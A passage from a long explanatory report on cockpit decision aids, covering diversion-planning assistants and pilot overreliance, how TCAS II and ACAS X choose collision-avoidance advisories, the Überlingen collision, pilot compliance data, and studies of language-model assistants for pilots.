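A status display can therefore work like a suggestion. If it marks every airport but one in red, the remaining airport looks like the one to choose. Someone also has to decide how bad a condition must be before it is marked red, which is the same kind of judgement as choosing the weights for a ranking. In the interviews, every pilot accepted the highlights in principle, but seven stressed that they have to make sense. The display might have caused less bias if it had marked a slightly wet runway in a weaker colour, or only when the aircraft needed most of the runway to stop. The experiment did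 not include such a design.

### How quickly pilots decided

The researchers expected recommendations to speed up decisions more than continuous support, but also to cause more overreliance. They found no such speed advantage. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster than the baseline group by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 seconds with continuous support and 119 seconds with the combined version. The three versions did not differ significantly from one another, and the 85-second difference from the baseline was also not significant at the usual 5% level.

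In the medical emergency, the combined group was 82 seconds faster than the group with only recommendations. Zhang and colleagues treat this as significant at a 10% threshold here, but the confidence interval runs from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. The baseline group was about as fast as the groups with only recommendations or only continuous support, because most pilots checked only the nearest airport. After the Hamburg closure, there was no time pressure, and which version pilots used made no measurable difference.

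The pilots' comments suggest why the combined version may be faster. While flying over the sea, some pilots with continuous support had already picked Casablanca for any urgent problem. When the assistant recommended Casablanca after the heart attack, six of the eight pilots in the combined group felt it confirmed their own view. Pilots with only recommendations got the same advice but were less prepared, so they had to check it first.

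The timing slightly favours continuous support, though, because it started only when the pilot opened the assistant or switched it to emergency mode, and so left out the time spent preparing beforehand. That preparation is still work, even though it takes little effort on a quiet flight and good crews do it anyway.

Preparation also didn't always help. After the engine failure, the pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine. The aircraft had moved on by then, so they had to look at the airports again. Before the Hamburg closure, most had planned for an emergency that required a quick landing. After it, they needed an airport near Hamburg that suited the passengers and the airline, so their plans were of little use.

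### Limits of the diversion experiment

Six of eight pilots chose Hanover, but that share is not an estimate of how often pilots would follow bad advice in service. Only one of the three scenarios tested overreliance, each pilot made only one decision in it, and the researchers built it to make the bad option attractive.

The order of the scenarios may also have mattered. Hanover always came last, after two cases in which nearly everyone accepted the assistant's choice. A real assistant would also be right most of the time, so this order is realistic, but it may have made the pilots less careful. In experiments reported in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), non-experts relied too much on an AI after using it repeatedly. If pilots react the same way, months of good suggestions could have a stronger effect than the two before Hanover.

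The assistant's hand-tuned score also ignored traffic. The table had no column for it, and the pilots knew that the score left out anything not in the table. A learned model can fail in ways that nobody can list in advance, which would be harder to guard against.

Each pilot also worked alone, whereas an airline crew has a second pilot who might have asked about traffic. The baseline was better than what crews have today, since it put all the information in one table. Several participants said that pilots at some airlines fill in such a table by hand. The experiment therefore compares recommendations with a well-organised table, and does not show whether recommendations would lead to better or worse decisions than current tools.

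Following a machine when it is wrong may not always count as overreliance. Zhang points out that it can be a sensible strategy if the machine is usually right. This defence is weaker for Hanover, because the pilots had been able to work out that traffic was missing and could have settled the matter with one question to air traffic control.

### What pilots want explained

Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked what the assistant takes into account. They wanted to know whether the flying time includes the approach, whether the fuel figure includes the final reserve, and whether the stopping margin allows for a technical failure. Few asked how the assistant reached its result, although designers often explain this to try to prevent overreliance. Three wanted to know why it recommended a certain airport, four asked how it weighted the criteria, and four asked why it highlighted something.

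A pilot's decision can depend on whether a displayed fuel figure includes the final reserve. Suppose the table shows 2,400 kg of fuel on arrival and the final reserve is 1,200 kg. The crew has 1,200 kg to spare if the figure includes the reserve, but 2,400 kg if the program has already subtracted it. Explaining the ranking formula would not help a pilot who has misread this number.

An explanation of the ranking would not have exposed the Hanover trap either, because it could truthfully have listed Hanover's good weather and short flying time without mentioning traffic. Stating beside the recommendation that the assistant has no traffic data might have worked better than the general warning at the start of the session, but nobody tested this.

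For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four pilots, three test pilots and a former airline pilot, who had an average of 9,230 flight hours. The pilots said a system should explain its suggestions, especially unexpected ones. They were more worried that it would create work when a situation became too complex for it, because the crew would have to dismiss unsuitable alerts or enter information by hand. "If everything goes as planned, flight automation is a dream", one of them said. Human factors researchers call automation clumsy when it saves work in quiet periods and adds work in busy ones.

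These pilots also described a form of help that needs little explanation. Many cockpit gauges have a green band for the normal range, so a pilot can see that the hydraulic pressure is fine without thinking about the exact number. The diversion assistant's colours work similarly, but acceptable braking action is harder to define than normal hydraulic pressure because it depends on the aircraft and the runway.

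Explanations may also be least effective for hard decisions, when people need them most. In Zhang's experiments with non-experts, explanations showing which features had influenced the AI reduced overreliance on it when decisions were easy, but not when they were hard. People who already have a good idea of the answer can use an explanation to spot a mistake, but others may find a wrong explanation just as convincing as a right one.

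The Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, a concept by Würfel and colleagues, is meant to help pilots choose an alternate airport. It would improve the information available to the crew, help them analyse the situation and generate options. The team interviewed pilots and watched videos of emergencies in simulator sessions. Pilots wanted help most when the workload was high, particularly with decisions such as choosing another airport at short notice. To make the output understandable from the start, the team would rather use terms and displays that suit a pilot's work than add an explanation of the computation afterwards. Tests with pilots would have to show whether this reduces overreliance.

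### Editing criteria and stating intentions

Pilots who used the assistant's recommendations could also change its criteria. Some did so because they disagreed with a preset limit, and others because their favourite airport was missing from the recommendations. They relaxed or removed criteria they considered unimportant and watched the ranking change. If their airport moved to the top, they took this as confirmation.

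Adjusting the criteria behind a suggestion lets pilots use it without simply accepting or rejecting it. Five pilots said they valued this. One reconsidered his choice of airport after nothing he changed got it recommended. But the method can also mislead, because pilots who relax the criteria until the machine recommends their preferred airport learn which criteria ruled it out without getting a second opinion. Crews sometimes misuse the FOR-DEC decision procedure in the same way.

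The pilots also wanted to pin airports to the top of the assistant's table, hide others and search for airports that were not listed. One suggested an empty column for pilots to fill in themselves, where they could have noted the traffic at Hanover, for example.

Stating a goal takes less work than editing a list of limits. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, by Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, describes a design in which the pilot ranks three intentions: passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort", meaning low mental effort. The assistant looks for routes that fit this order and scores each one on all three. Safety and the legal fuel minimum are fixed, so the pilot cannot trade them for comfort or profit.

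Six airline pilots with an average of about 9,000 flight hours tried a mock-up on a flight from Marseille to Munich, with bad weather typical of each season. They compared three versions:

- The first always offered three routes that served the pilot's top intention.
- The second offered a single route when the weather threat was minor and otherwise worked like the first.
- The third offered two routes. One spread the losses on the other two intentions as evenly as possible, and the other weighed these losses against the gain on the first.

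The pilots liked the version with three routes best. They decided fastest with the version that could offer a single route, and Hentati and colleagues suspect that some accepted this route even if it was not the best one for them. The pilots easily understood passenger comfort and profitability but were less sure what cognitive comfort meant, so they could not predict the effect of choosing it. The test had six pilots and did not measure how good their decisions were, so it cannot show which design works best.

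Another option, proposed by several participants in the diversion experiment, is for the assistant to show its recommendation only after the pilot has decided. One participant compared this to a captain asking for the first officer's view before giving their own, because a first officer who hears the captain's choice first will probably agree with it.

Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in other fields in which this kind of delay reduced overreliance. The delay also made the systems less pleasant to use and left people without help while they formed their first opinion. Combining it with continuous support could solve the second problem, because the pilot would have the table and its highlights from the start. In an urgent emergency, however, the crew may not have time to make the decision twice.

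### When a suggestion is worth having

In the diversion experiment, 17 of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added to their version, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some critics felt that a recommendation takes the decision away from the pilot. Supporters said that monitoring and questioning the system is part of the job. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline version provided.

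But six pilots found the amount of information in the full table overwhelming, and 14 said that recommendations or a ranking helped them focus on good options quickly. Even without recommendations, a list sorted by flying time influences which airports pilots consider, since most of them looked only at the first option in the medical emergency.

Four pilots pointed out that a machine can also correct human errors. It can suggest a good airport that the crew does not know well, and time pressure does not make it overlook a closed runway. The crews in NASA's experiment who crashed at Colorado Springs would probably have done better with the planner's top-ranked runway. Scenarios like Hanover cannot measure this benefit, because they test only what happens when the machine is wrong.

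In the helicopter experiment, the display with the suggested route hid a shortcut from six of the eight pilots, but it also gave them a better idea of their fuel. On the course without new weather, pilots with the suggested route never overestimated how far their fuel would take them over the whole course. They did so four times with the baseline display and five times with the constraint-based one. The suggested route came with the extra distance for each leg, so the pilots did not have to estimate the detours themselves.

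A pilot who already has a plan can benefit from a suggestion without following it. If the suggestion matches the plan, the pilot can act sooner, and if it differs, the pilot has a reason to check the plan again. Zhang therefore recommends showing suggestions towards the end of the decision process. This works for a diversion, which usually leaves minutes or even hours to decide. A pilot with only seconds to act has no time to form a plan first, and can only follow the suggestion or ignore it.

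## Collision avoidance, where pilots must follow the machine

A crew can compare a suggested diversion airport with others, ask air traffic control about it or ignore it, but must start following a resolution advisory within five seconds. The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, issues these instructions and has been in service since 1990. The United States has required it since the end of 1993 on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats. At least 25,000 aircraft now carry it, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation. TCAS II works independently of air traffic control and is a last resort when controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart.

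Airlines began looking for a collision-avoidance device in 1955. Prototypes from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but near busy airports they would have given so many unnecessary alarms that crews would have stopped believing them. Collisions between airliners and light aircraft over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986 led the FAA to develop TCAS and Congress to require it.

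### How TCAS II chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS II repeats the following steps about once a second:

1. **Surveillance.** It sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay of the reply gives the distance. The antenna also measures the direction, but too inaccurately to support a turn instruction, so all advisories are vertical.
2. **Time to closest approach.** It divides the distance by the closing speed. Two airliners that are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds left.
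3. **Traffic advisory.** If the time falls below a first threshold and the altitudes are also close or converging, a voice announces "Traffic, traffic". The crew looks for the other aircraft and prepares to respond, but must not manoeuvre yet.
4. **Resolution advisory.** At a second threshold, TCAS II compares a climb with a descent and normally picks the one that gives more vertical separation. It then chooses the mildest instruction that achieves the required separation, which may be just "Level off".
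5. **Coordination.** If both aircraft have the system, the two units exchange messages over a data link so that one goes up and the other down. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.
6. **Revision.** TCAS II strengthens, weakens or reverses the advisory as the encounter develops, and announces "Clear of conflict" when the aircraft are moving apart.

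The thresholds depend on altitude. Longer warnings give more protection but also more unnecessary alarms.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft |
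| 20,000 to 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft |

Simple division fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 36 knots, the aircraft get only 0.01 nautical miles closer each second, so a 35-second threshold would not trigger until they were 0.35 nautical miles apart. A slight turn could then cause a collision before anyone had time to react. TCAS II therefore uses a modified time:

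time = (r − D² / r) / closing speed

Here r is the distance and D is a safety distance, 1.1 nautical miles at cruising altitude. With this formula, the slow overtaking aircraft triggers the advisory at about 1.3 nautical miles. The correction makes little difference to fast head-on encounters.

The system also has to assume how the pilot will respond. For a first climb or descent, it assumes a delay of 5 seconds, an acceleration of a quarter of gravity and a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With 35 seconds left, an aircraft that starts level would climb for 30 seconds and gain about 710 feet (25 × 30, minus about 40 feet lost while it builds up speed). If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react, the gain is only about 585 feet, just under TCAS II's 600-foot target at that altitude.

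### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS II issued a climb advisory and the Boeing's issued a descend advisory. The controller did not know about either advisory and repeated the order to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS II, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

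Either the controller's instructions or the advisories could have prevented the collision on their own. The Tupolev would have passed below the Boeing, as the controller intended, if the Boeing had stayed level, and above it if both crews had followed their advisories. Because these two solutions were incompatible, the crews needed a rule about which to follow.

In the earlier calculation, two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 35 seconds from meeting, when one gets a climb advisory and the other a descend advisory. If both crews comply, the aircraft pass about 1,420 feet apart vertically. If one crew complies and the other stays level, the separation is about 710 feet. If the aircraft told to climb descends instead, both descend together with no vertical separation.

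The rule could not simply have given the controller priority, because a controller instructs one aircraft at a time, often with older altitude data than TCAS II has, and does not know about an advisory until a pilot reports it. Even if every crew obeyed controllers first, an instruction to one crew could conflict with the advisory the other crew was already following. TCAS II coordinates the manoeuvres of both aircraft.

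Under current international and European rules, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. If a controller gives a conflicting order, the pilot answers "Unable, TCAS RA". Once a pilot has reported an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "Clear of conflict". Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over TCAS II.

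The rules still leave the captain "best judgement and full authority" to avert a collision. When a pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, the system is human-in-the-loop, because the aircraft does not manoeuvre until the pilot acts. But the pilot normally has to judge only whether following the advisory would be unsafe.

A software fault also contributed to the danger. TCAS II can reverse an advisory that is not working, but version 7.0, which both aircraft had, could not do so when two aircraft descended or climbed together within 100 feet of each other. EUROCONTROL counts eight more such cases in European airspace in the following five years. Version 7.1 checks whether its own aircraft is following its advisory. If one crew moves the wrong way, the system reverses the advisory for the crew that is complying, provided at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds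 remain. Europe required version 7.1 on all airliners from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

### How ACAS X weighs uncertainty

TCAS II compares estimates with fixed thresholds and calculates the remaining time as if the aircraft were on a collision course. That assumption is cautious, but it produces advisories for aircraft that would have passed safely. The FAA has funded a replacement, ACAS X, since 2009. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, gets its advisories from a table that engineers compute in advance.

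Each entry in the table gives the cost of one advisory in one situation. The situation consists of the time to closest approach, the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and any advisory already in force. Engineers assign a very high cost to a collision and lower costs to an unnecessary alert, a reversal or an instruction to cross the other aircraft's altitude. A computer then starts at the closest approach and works backwards, one second at a time:

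cost(s, a) = immediate cost of a + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × lowest cost available in s′

Here s is the present situation, a is an advisory and s′ is a possible situation one second later. The probabilities P come from a statistical model of how aircraft move. "No advisory" is one of the choices for a, and its cost takes into account that the system can still issue an advisory later. Waiting a few seconds may therefore have the lowest cost if the other aircraft is likely to level off.

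In flight, the system does not have an exact value for the present situation either, because its measurements contain errors. It gives each possible situation a probability and averages the costs:

average cost of a = Σ p(s) × cost(s, a)

In this invented example, another aircraft is approaching from below. The measurements suggest that it is levelling off, but it may still be climbing fast.

| Possible situation | Probability | Cost of no advisory | Cost of "Climb" |
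|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 97% | 0 | 5 |
| Still climbing fast | 3% | 100 | 10 |
| Average | | **3.0** | 5.2 |

The system issues no advisory because that choice has the lower average penalty. If the probability of a fast climb rises to 10%, the average penalty becomes 10 for no advisory and 5.5 for "Climb", so the system issues "Climb". The choice switches when the probability is just over 5%.

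The uncertainty therefore affects the instruction, but the pilot never sees it. The voice announces "Climb, climb" in the same way whether the probability of a fast climb is 6% or 99%. The engineers have already done the weighing that a pilot would have to do to apply the follow-or-reject threshold. Showing the 6% could do harm because a pilot might take it as a reason to wait, even though the calculation already allows for the 94% chance that the advisory is unnecessary.

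ACAS Xa also uses ADS-B, in which aircraft broadcast their own position. These broadcasts are more precise than TCAS II's measurements, but spoofing can corrupt them. ACAS Xa therefore checks each broadcast track with its own radio signals before using it for a resolution advisory, and uses its own measurements if the check fails.

### Safety and alert rates

Engineers express the benefit of a collision avoidance system as a risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. A ratio of 0% would mean that it prevents every collision. The ratio also includes collisions that the system causes, for example by sending an aircraft into the path of another one that it has not detected. A European validation study, which EUROCONTROL summarises in its guide, compared the two systems in simulations:

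| Measure | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% |
| Resolution advisories in 12 million simulated flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters with a resolution advisory | 97% | 85% |
| Encounters without a traffic advisory at least 5 s before the resolution advisory | 71 | 104 |

ACAS Xa lowers the remaining risk by 16%, or by 24% when the other aircraft broadcasts its position, and issues about 60% fewer resolution advisories. If one of the two crews ignores its advisory, the safety improvement is about 47%. FAA studies similarly found a 20% safety improvement on a model of US encounters and 65% fewer alerts on recorded US radar tracks.

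ACAS Xa has some disadvantages compared with TCAS II. It gives no resolution advisory in 15% of very close encounters, all involving aircraft that converge very slowly, though simulations found that this did not harm safety. TCAS II is more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft have a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa also more often gives crews less than five seconds to prepare.

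The risk ratios cover only the decision logic, not problems such as poor surveillance. A ratio of 4.9% means that TCAS II cuts the risk by a factor of about 20 in the model. An older EUROCONTROL study gives a more cautious estimate, that TCAS II cuts the risk for a single aircraft by a factor of more than three, whatever equipment other aircraft carry. According to EUROCONTROL, the pilots' response affects TCAS II's performance more than any other factor.

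### The slow arrival of ACAS X

In November 2022, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, added ACAS Xa to the international standards through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. Europe has allowed airliners to carry it since March 2025, and EASA accepts either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa as the required equipment. In April 2025, however, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and it was uncertain when manufacturers would offer the equipment.

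An optional extension, ACAS Xo, reduces unwanted alerts when aircraft approach parallel runways or when a pilot is keeping another aircraft in sight. The pilot selects the other aircraft, and the system applies different alerting rules to it or suppresses alerts about it. As of April 2025, Europe had no operating procedures for ACAS Xo.

Wider use of ADS-B receivers could make these systems easier to introduce. *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision* (Noëth, 2026) reports an agreement in principle to require a receiver on aircraft that already broadcast their position. A receiver alone does not provide resolution advisories, so this would not require aircraft to have ACAS X.

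### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, concluded from radar recordings of the busiest part of European airspace that pilots often do not fly resolution advisories correctly. The recordings cover 12 months and about 9 million flight hours, with 1,242 first advisories. The researchers excluded advisories that required no response or ended within eight seconds.

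The compliance rate depends on how researchers grade the responses. One method allows for the time an aircraft needs to change direction, for example when a descending aircraft gets a climb advisory. By this method, pilots were following 55% of first advisories correctly after 8 seconds and 54% after 12 seconds. The other responses were too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), cites much worse figures from the same research, with 38% of responses correct and 34% in the opposite direction. The difference probably comes from the grading method.

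Climb and descend advisories may be the hardest to follow. The EUROCONTROL slides *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020) put compliance with these at no more than 30%, with up to 22% of responses in the wrong direction. Some responses may have been misjudged because they were assessed from radar, which updates only every few seconds and is less accurate than an aircraft's own flight data. Even by the most favourable figure, though, pilots failed to respond correctly to almost half of the advisories.

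EUROCONTROL lists several reasons why pilots respond wrongly to advisories. Some misread the display or misunderstand the spoken advisory, some give priority to the controller's instructions, and others see an aircraft and decide for themselves how to avoid it. Relying on sight is risky because the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and the other crew may be manoeuvring in response to its own advisory.

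Bad wording caused some errors. In version 7.0, the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. Researchers found 15 cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". The new instruction is now the most common first advisory, at 64% in the European recordings.

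Pilots also have reasons to doubt the system. Most advisories come when an aircraft is within 2,000 feet of the altitude at which it is about to level off. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. With 500 feet left to climb, it is 1,500 feet below the other aircraft and would reach the same altitude in 30 seconds if it kept climbing. TCAS II does not receive the altitude selected on the autopilot, so it can issue an advisory even though the crew is about to level off. If the airliner climbed at 1,500 feet per minute instead, it would still be 40 seconds from the other aircraft's altitude when it levelled off, which is above the 35-second threshold. International guidance therefore recommends climbing or descending at less than 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet when another aircraft is near the next level.

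TCAS II has no information about the pilot's plan to level off, just as the diversion assistant had no traffic data. But the pilot does not know whether the other crew will also level off as planned, and so cannot tell in time whether the advisory is unnecessary.

Pilots get little practice with real resolution advisories. Data from several airlines show about one per 3,000 short- and medium-haul flights, so a pilot who makes 500 such flights a year would get one about every six years. Traffic advisories come about once every 14 flights. Crews therefore hear "Traffic, traffic" more than 200 times for each resolution advisory, and nearly always they don't have to do anything.

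### Autopilots that fly the advisory

On most aircraft, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the resolution advisory by hand. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly it. If the autopilot is on, it begins the manoeuvre within 3 to 5 seconds and steers towards the required vertical speed, with a margin of 200 feet per minute for most climb and descend advisories. The crew checks that the vertical speed reaches the green zone on the display. A pilot who prefers to fly by hand can follow the flight director.

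The aircraft responds to the advisory without waiting for approval, so the pilot becomes a supervisor. The automatic response is designed to be at least as good as a manual one, and it removes the risk that the pilot mishears the instruction or reacts too slowly. But a pilot who distrusts the advisory can still disconnect the autopilot. Airbus has installed the function on all A350s and A380s, on A330s built since April 2012 and on the A320 family since February 2017. In September 2021 about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft flew with it enabled.

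Another Airbus function reduces unnecessary advisories. After a traffic advisory, it slows the climb or descent as the aircraft approaches the selected altitude. As of April 2025, neither function was available with ACAS Xa, so an airline that switched from TCAS II would have lost both.

ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, normally responds automatically and starts the manoeuvre within one second, compared with 5 to 10 seconds for a remote pilot's first response.

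### When binding advice makes sense

The most obvious reason for making an advisory binding is lack of time. A pilot who may collide with another aircraft in 15 to 35 seconds cannot first work out a plan, though a crew choosing a diversion airport usually can.

Urgency alone, however, does not justify requiring pilots to follow a machine. Pilots in the icing experiment also had to act quickly, but wrong information from the aid greatly increased the number of stalls. An unnecessary resolution advisory usually does much less harm. Most advisories require the aircraft to deviate by no more than a few hundred feet, and TCAS II can revise them every second. Pilots can therefore reasonably follow an advisory even when it is probably unnecessary, as long as wrong advisories rarely create a new danger.

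The task is also narrow. TCAS II has to keep aircraft apart vertically for less than a minute, and it can do this using distances and altitudes, without information about hospitals, passengers' connections or the company's preferences. Engineers can simulate millions of encounters and measure how closely the aircraft pass, whereas a diversion often has no agreed right answer.

Even a task as narrow as collision avoidance depends on good inputs. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over Brazil, and all 154 people on the 737 died. Both aircraft had TCAS II, but the jet's transponder had stopped working, so the 737's system could not detect it. Pilots who have a duty to follow advisories still need to look for traffic when there is no advisory.

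Long validation makes it easier to defend a rule that pilots must obey a system, but the system may still have faults. TCAS II went through several versions and a worldwide evaluation before version 7.0, yet the reversal fault was discovered only in service. Regulators who require pilots to obey a system therefore also need to monitor its performance and get corrections into aircraft quickly.

The best reason to require every crew to comply is that the aircraft must coordinate. A pilot who rejects a suggested airport mainly affects their own flight, but one who rejects a climb advisory and descends may hit the aircraft that is descending to avoid them, even if descending would have been safe had the other crew done nothing. Pilots cannot judge such a manoeuvre from their own aircraft alone, because its safety depends on what the other crew has just been told to do.

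## Language-model assistants in the cockpit

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage by repeatedly estimating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. An assistant built on one can answer almost any question in ordinary sentences, so it could help a pilot who faces an unusual fault and has no time to search a manual of several hundred pages. But nobody can check all its answers in advance, whereas TCAS II issues a short list of fixed instructions, and engineers can test the logic behind them in millions of simulated encounters.

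### How an assistant produces an answer

Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, describe an assistant that they built at Stanford for a simulated Airbus A320neo. It works in five steps:

1. The pilot types a question, or the aircraft raises one of its general alarms, the master warning or master caution. After an alarm, the assistant gives advice without waiting for a question.
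2. Software in the simulator sends the flight data and all fault messages to a server.
3. The server searches the aircraft's manuals and other documents, divided into short passages, and picks the ten that best match the situation.
4. It combines these passages with the flight data and with the runways and weather at nearby airports.
5. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, generates a short answer from this material. The server keeps the conversation, so the pilot can ask follow-up questions.

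Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. To find matching passages, the server converts each passage and the query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, use cosine similarity for this comparison:

similarity = (q · v) / (|q| × |v|)

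Here q is the embedding of the question and v is the embedding of the passage. If embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (5, 0) would score 0.6. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. A high score means two texts are about similar things. Passages on take-off flaps from the manuals of two aircraft could therefore score almost the same, even if one instruction is to extend the flaps and the other is to retract them.

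Three professional pilots tried the Stanford assistant in two simulated emergencies. In one emergency, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle, and the assistant advised the pilots to land because more systems might fail if they stayed in the air. Those who followed the advice dealt with the emergency faster than those who did not, but three pilots are too few to generalize from. The pilots most valued the list of diversion airports with reasons, and all three wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing.

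### Where a false statement can enter

Speech recognition can get a runway number wrong, and the rest of the system then answers the wrong question. Preparing the documents can also introduce errors. Immordino and colleagues warn that automatic extraction often separates the figures in a table from their footnotes, so a landing distance for a dry runway could look valid for a wet one. They use ChatGPT 5.2 to rewrite each table as text, but this could also change a figure.

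Retrieval is a bigger problem, according to the research that Immordino and colleagues review. Many wrong or incomplete answers occur because the search missed the right passage. The language model still answers, and the most likely continuation may be a rule that holds for most aircraft but not for this one. Missing data can also cause wrong answers. The Stanford assistant had no NOTAMs, so it could have recommended an airport with a closed runway.

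A language model can write a false answer as smoothly as a true one, because it produces both in the same way. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as controllers. The models often sounded like controllers but did not make the right decisions. When given a sample transcript to imitate, eight of the nine produced wording closer to a real controller's, but their scores from an automated judge did not improve.

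When asked how sure it is, a language model replies with more generated text, and Immordino and colleagues cite evidence that such self-reported confidence is often a poor guide to correctness. The probabilities the model calculates for each word can be a better signal, though they partly measure the choice of words. If a model splits its probability between "Flaps up" and "Retract the flaps", each phrase looks uncertain even though both mean the same thing. Engineers would have to check the calibration of either measure before showing it to a pilot.

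*Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) cites earlier research in which even language models with specialist training gave false answers to 15–25% of technical questions, and some of those answers referred to regulations that do not exist.

### The simulator study with 23 pilots

*A Pilot Study*, presented at a workshop in March 2025, tested what happens when pilots use such a system in an emergency. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, from MIT and a company called Dynamic Object Language Labs, randomly assigned 23 volunteers to one of two assistants.

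The control group had Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers gave it the aircraft's manuals, information about runways and airspace, and instructional videos from YouTube. Pilots could speak or type to it, and it answered only when they asked.

The other group had LISA, the team's own system. It monitors airspeed, engine speed and other flight data, and compares the situation with reports of past accidents and near-accidents. It uses rules and machine learning to issue short spoken and written alerts without being asked. Before take-off, for example, it warned a pilot about the choice of runway and reminded the pilot to set the flaps.

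Both scenarios recreated the conditions of real accidents in mountainous terrain. The pilots flew a fully loaded single-engine Beech G36 from Telluride, Colorado, at 39°C. Hot, thin air reduces lift and engine power, so the aircraft performed as it would at about 14,000 feet in standard conditions.

In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed. The only sign was that it reached 2,500 revolutions per minute on take-off instead of at least 2,650. Pilots passed if they rejected the take-off.

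In the second, the engine worked, but the wind favoured runway 09, which slopes uphill towards a canyon. Taking off in the other direction was safer despite the tailwind. The flaps also had to be up, whereas most training aircraft take off better with them slightly extended. Pilots had two attempts and passed if they climbed to 14,500 feet.

| Result | Claude 3 Opus with documents | LISA |
|---|---|---|
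| Rejected the take-off with the faulty engine | 0 of 11 | 80% |
| Climbed safely in the second scenario | 4 of 11 (36%) | 100% |

All 11 control pilots crashed in the first scenario. In the second, nine of them did not use the language model, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to frustration and lost trust. The other two asked it about flaps, got the wrong answer (to extend them slightly), and crashed. The correct setting was in the 419-page aircraft manual, which the model could search.

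The false advice contributed to the two crashes, but the pilots might have crashed without it. Five of the nine control pilots who did not use the model also crashed. If the two who kept using it had been picked at random from all 11 pilots, there would have been a 38% chance that both were among the seven who crashed. The evidence against the model is therefore its false advice rather than the crash rate. Claude 3 Opus is also old, so the study does not show how often current models make this mistake.

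The size of the LISA group is unclear. If 11 of the 23 pilots were in the control group, 12 would remain, but 80% of 12 is not a whole number. The paper leaves out pilots who declined to fly, which may explain the mismatch. Declining was a safe choice, so leaving them out may also make the scenarios look deadlier than they were. LISA's advantage is unlikely to be luck, even with small groups. If the LISA group had ten pilots, chance alone would produce a difference this large in its favour about once in 4,500 trials for the first scenario and once in 350 for the second.

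The cause of the advantage is less clear. LISA received live flight data and gave alerts without being asked, while the control pilots had to suspect a problem and ask about it. A pilot who has not noticed that the engine speed is low will not ask about it. The study therefore compares two designs that differ in several ways, and does not show how well a language model would perform if it monitored the same data and gave its own alerts, as the Stanford assistant does.

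The scenarios also suited LISA because they were the kind found in the accident reports it uses, and Arnold and colleagues call the solution "trivial if presented with the right information". The paper reports no false alerts from LISA, so we cannot tell from the study whether pilots would have followed one. In the icing experiment, wrong information from an aid made stalls far more common. Testing LISA on many routine flights would show how often it interrupts the pilot for no reason.

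The researchers have a stake in the result because they designed LISA. Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025), a promotional profile of Paul Robertson, president of Dynamic Object Language Labs, says the team is turning LISA into a product line called "First Officer". The pilots did not know which system was the team's own, which reduces one source of bias, but the team chose the scenarios and the competing system.

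### Tests on emergency procedures

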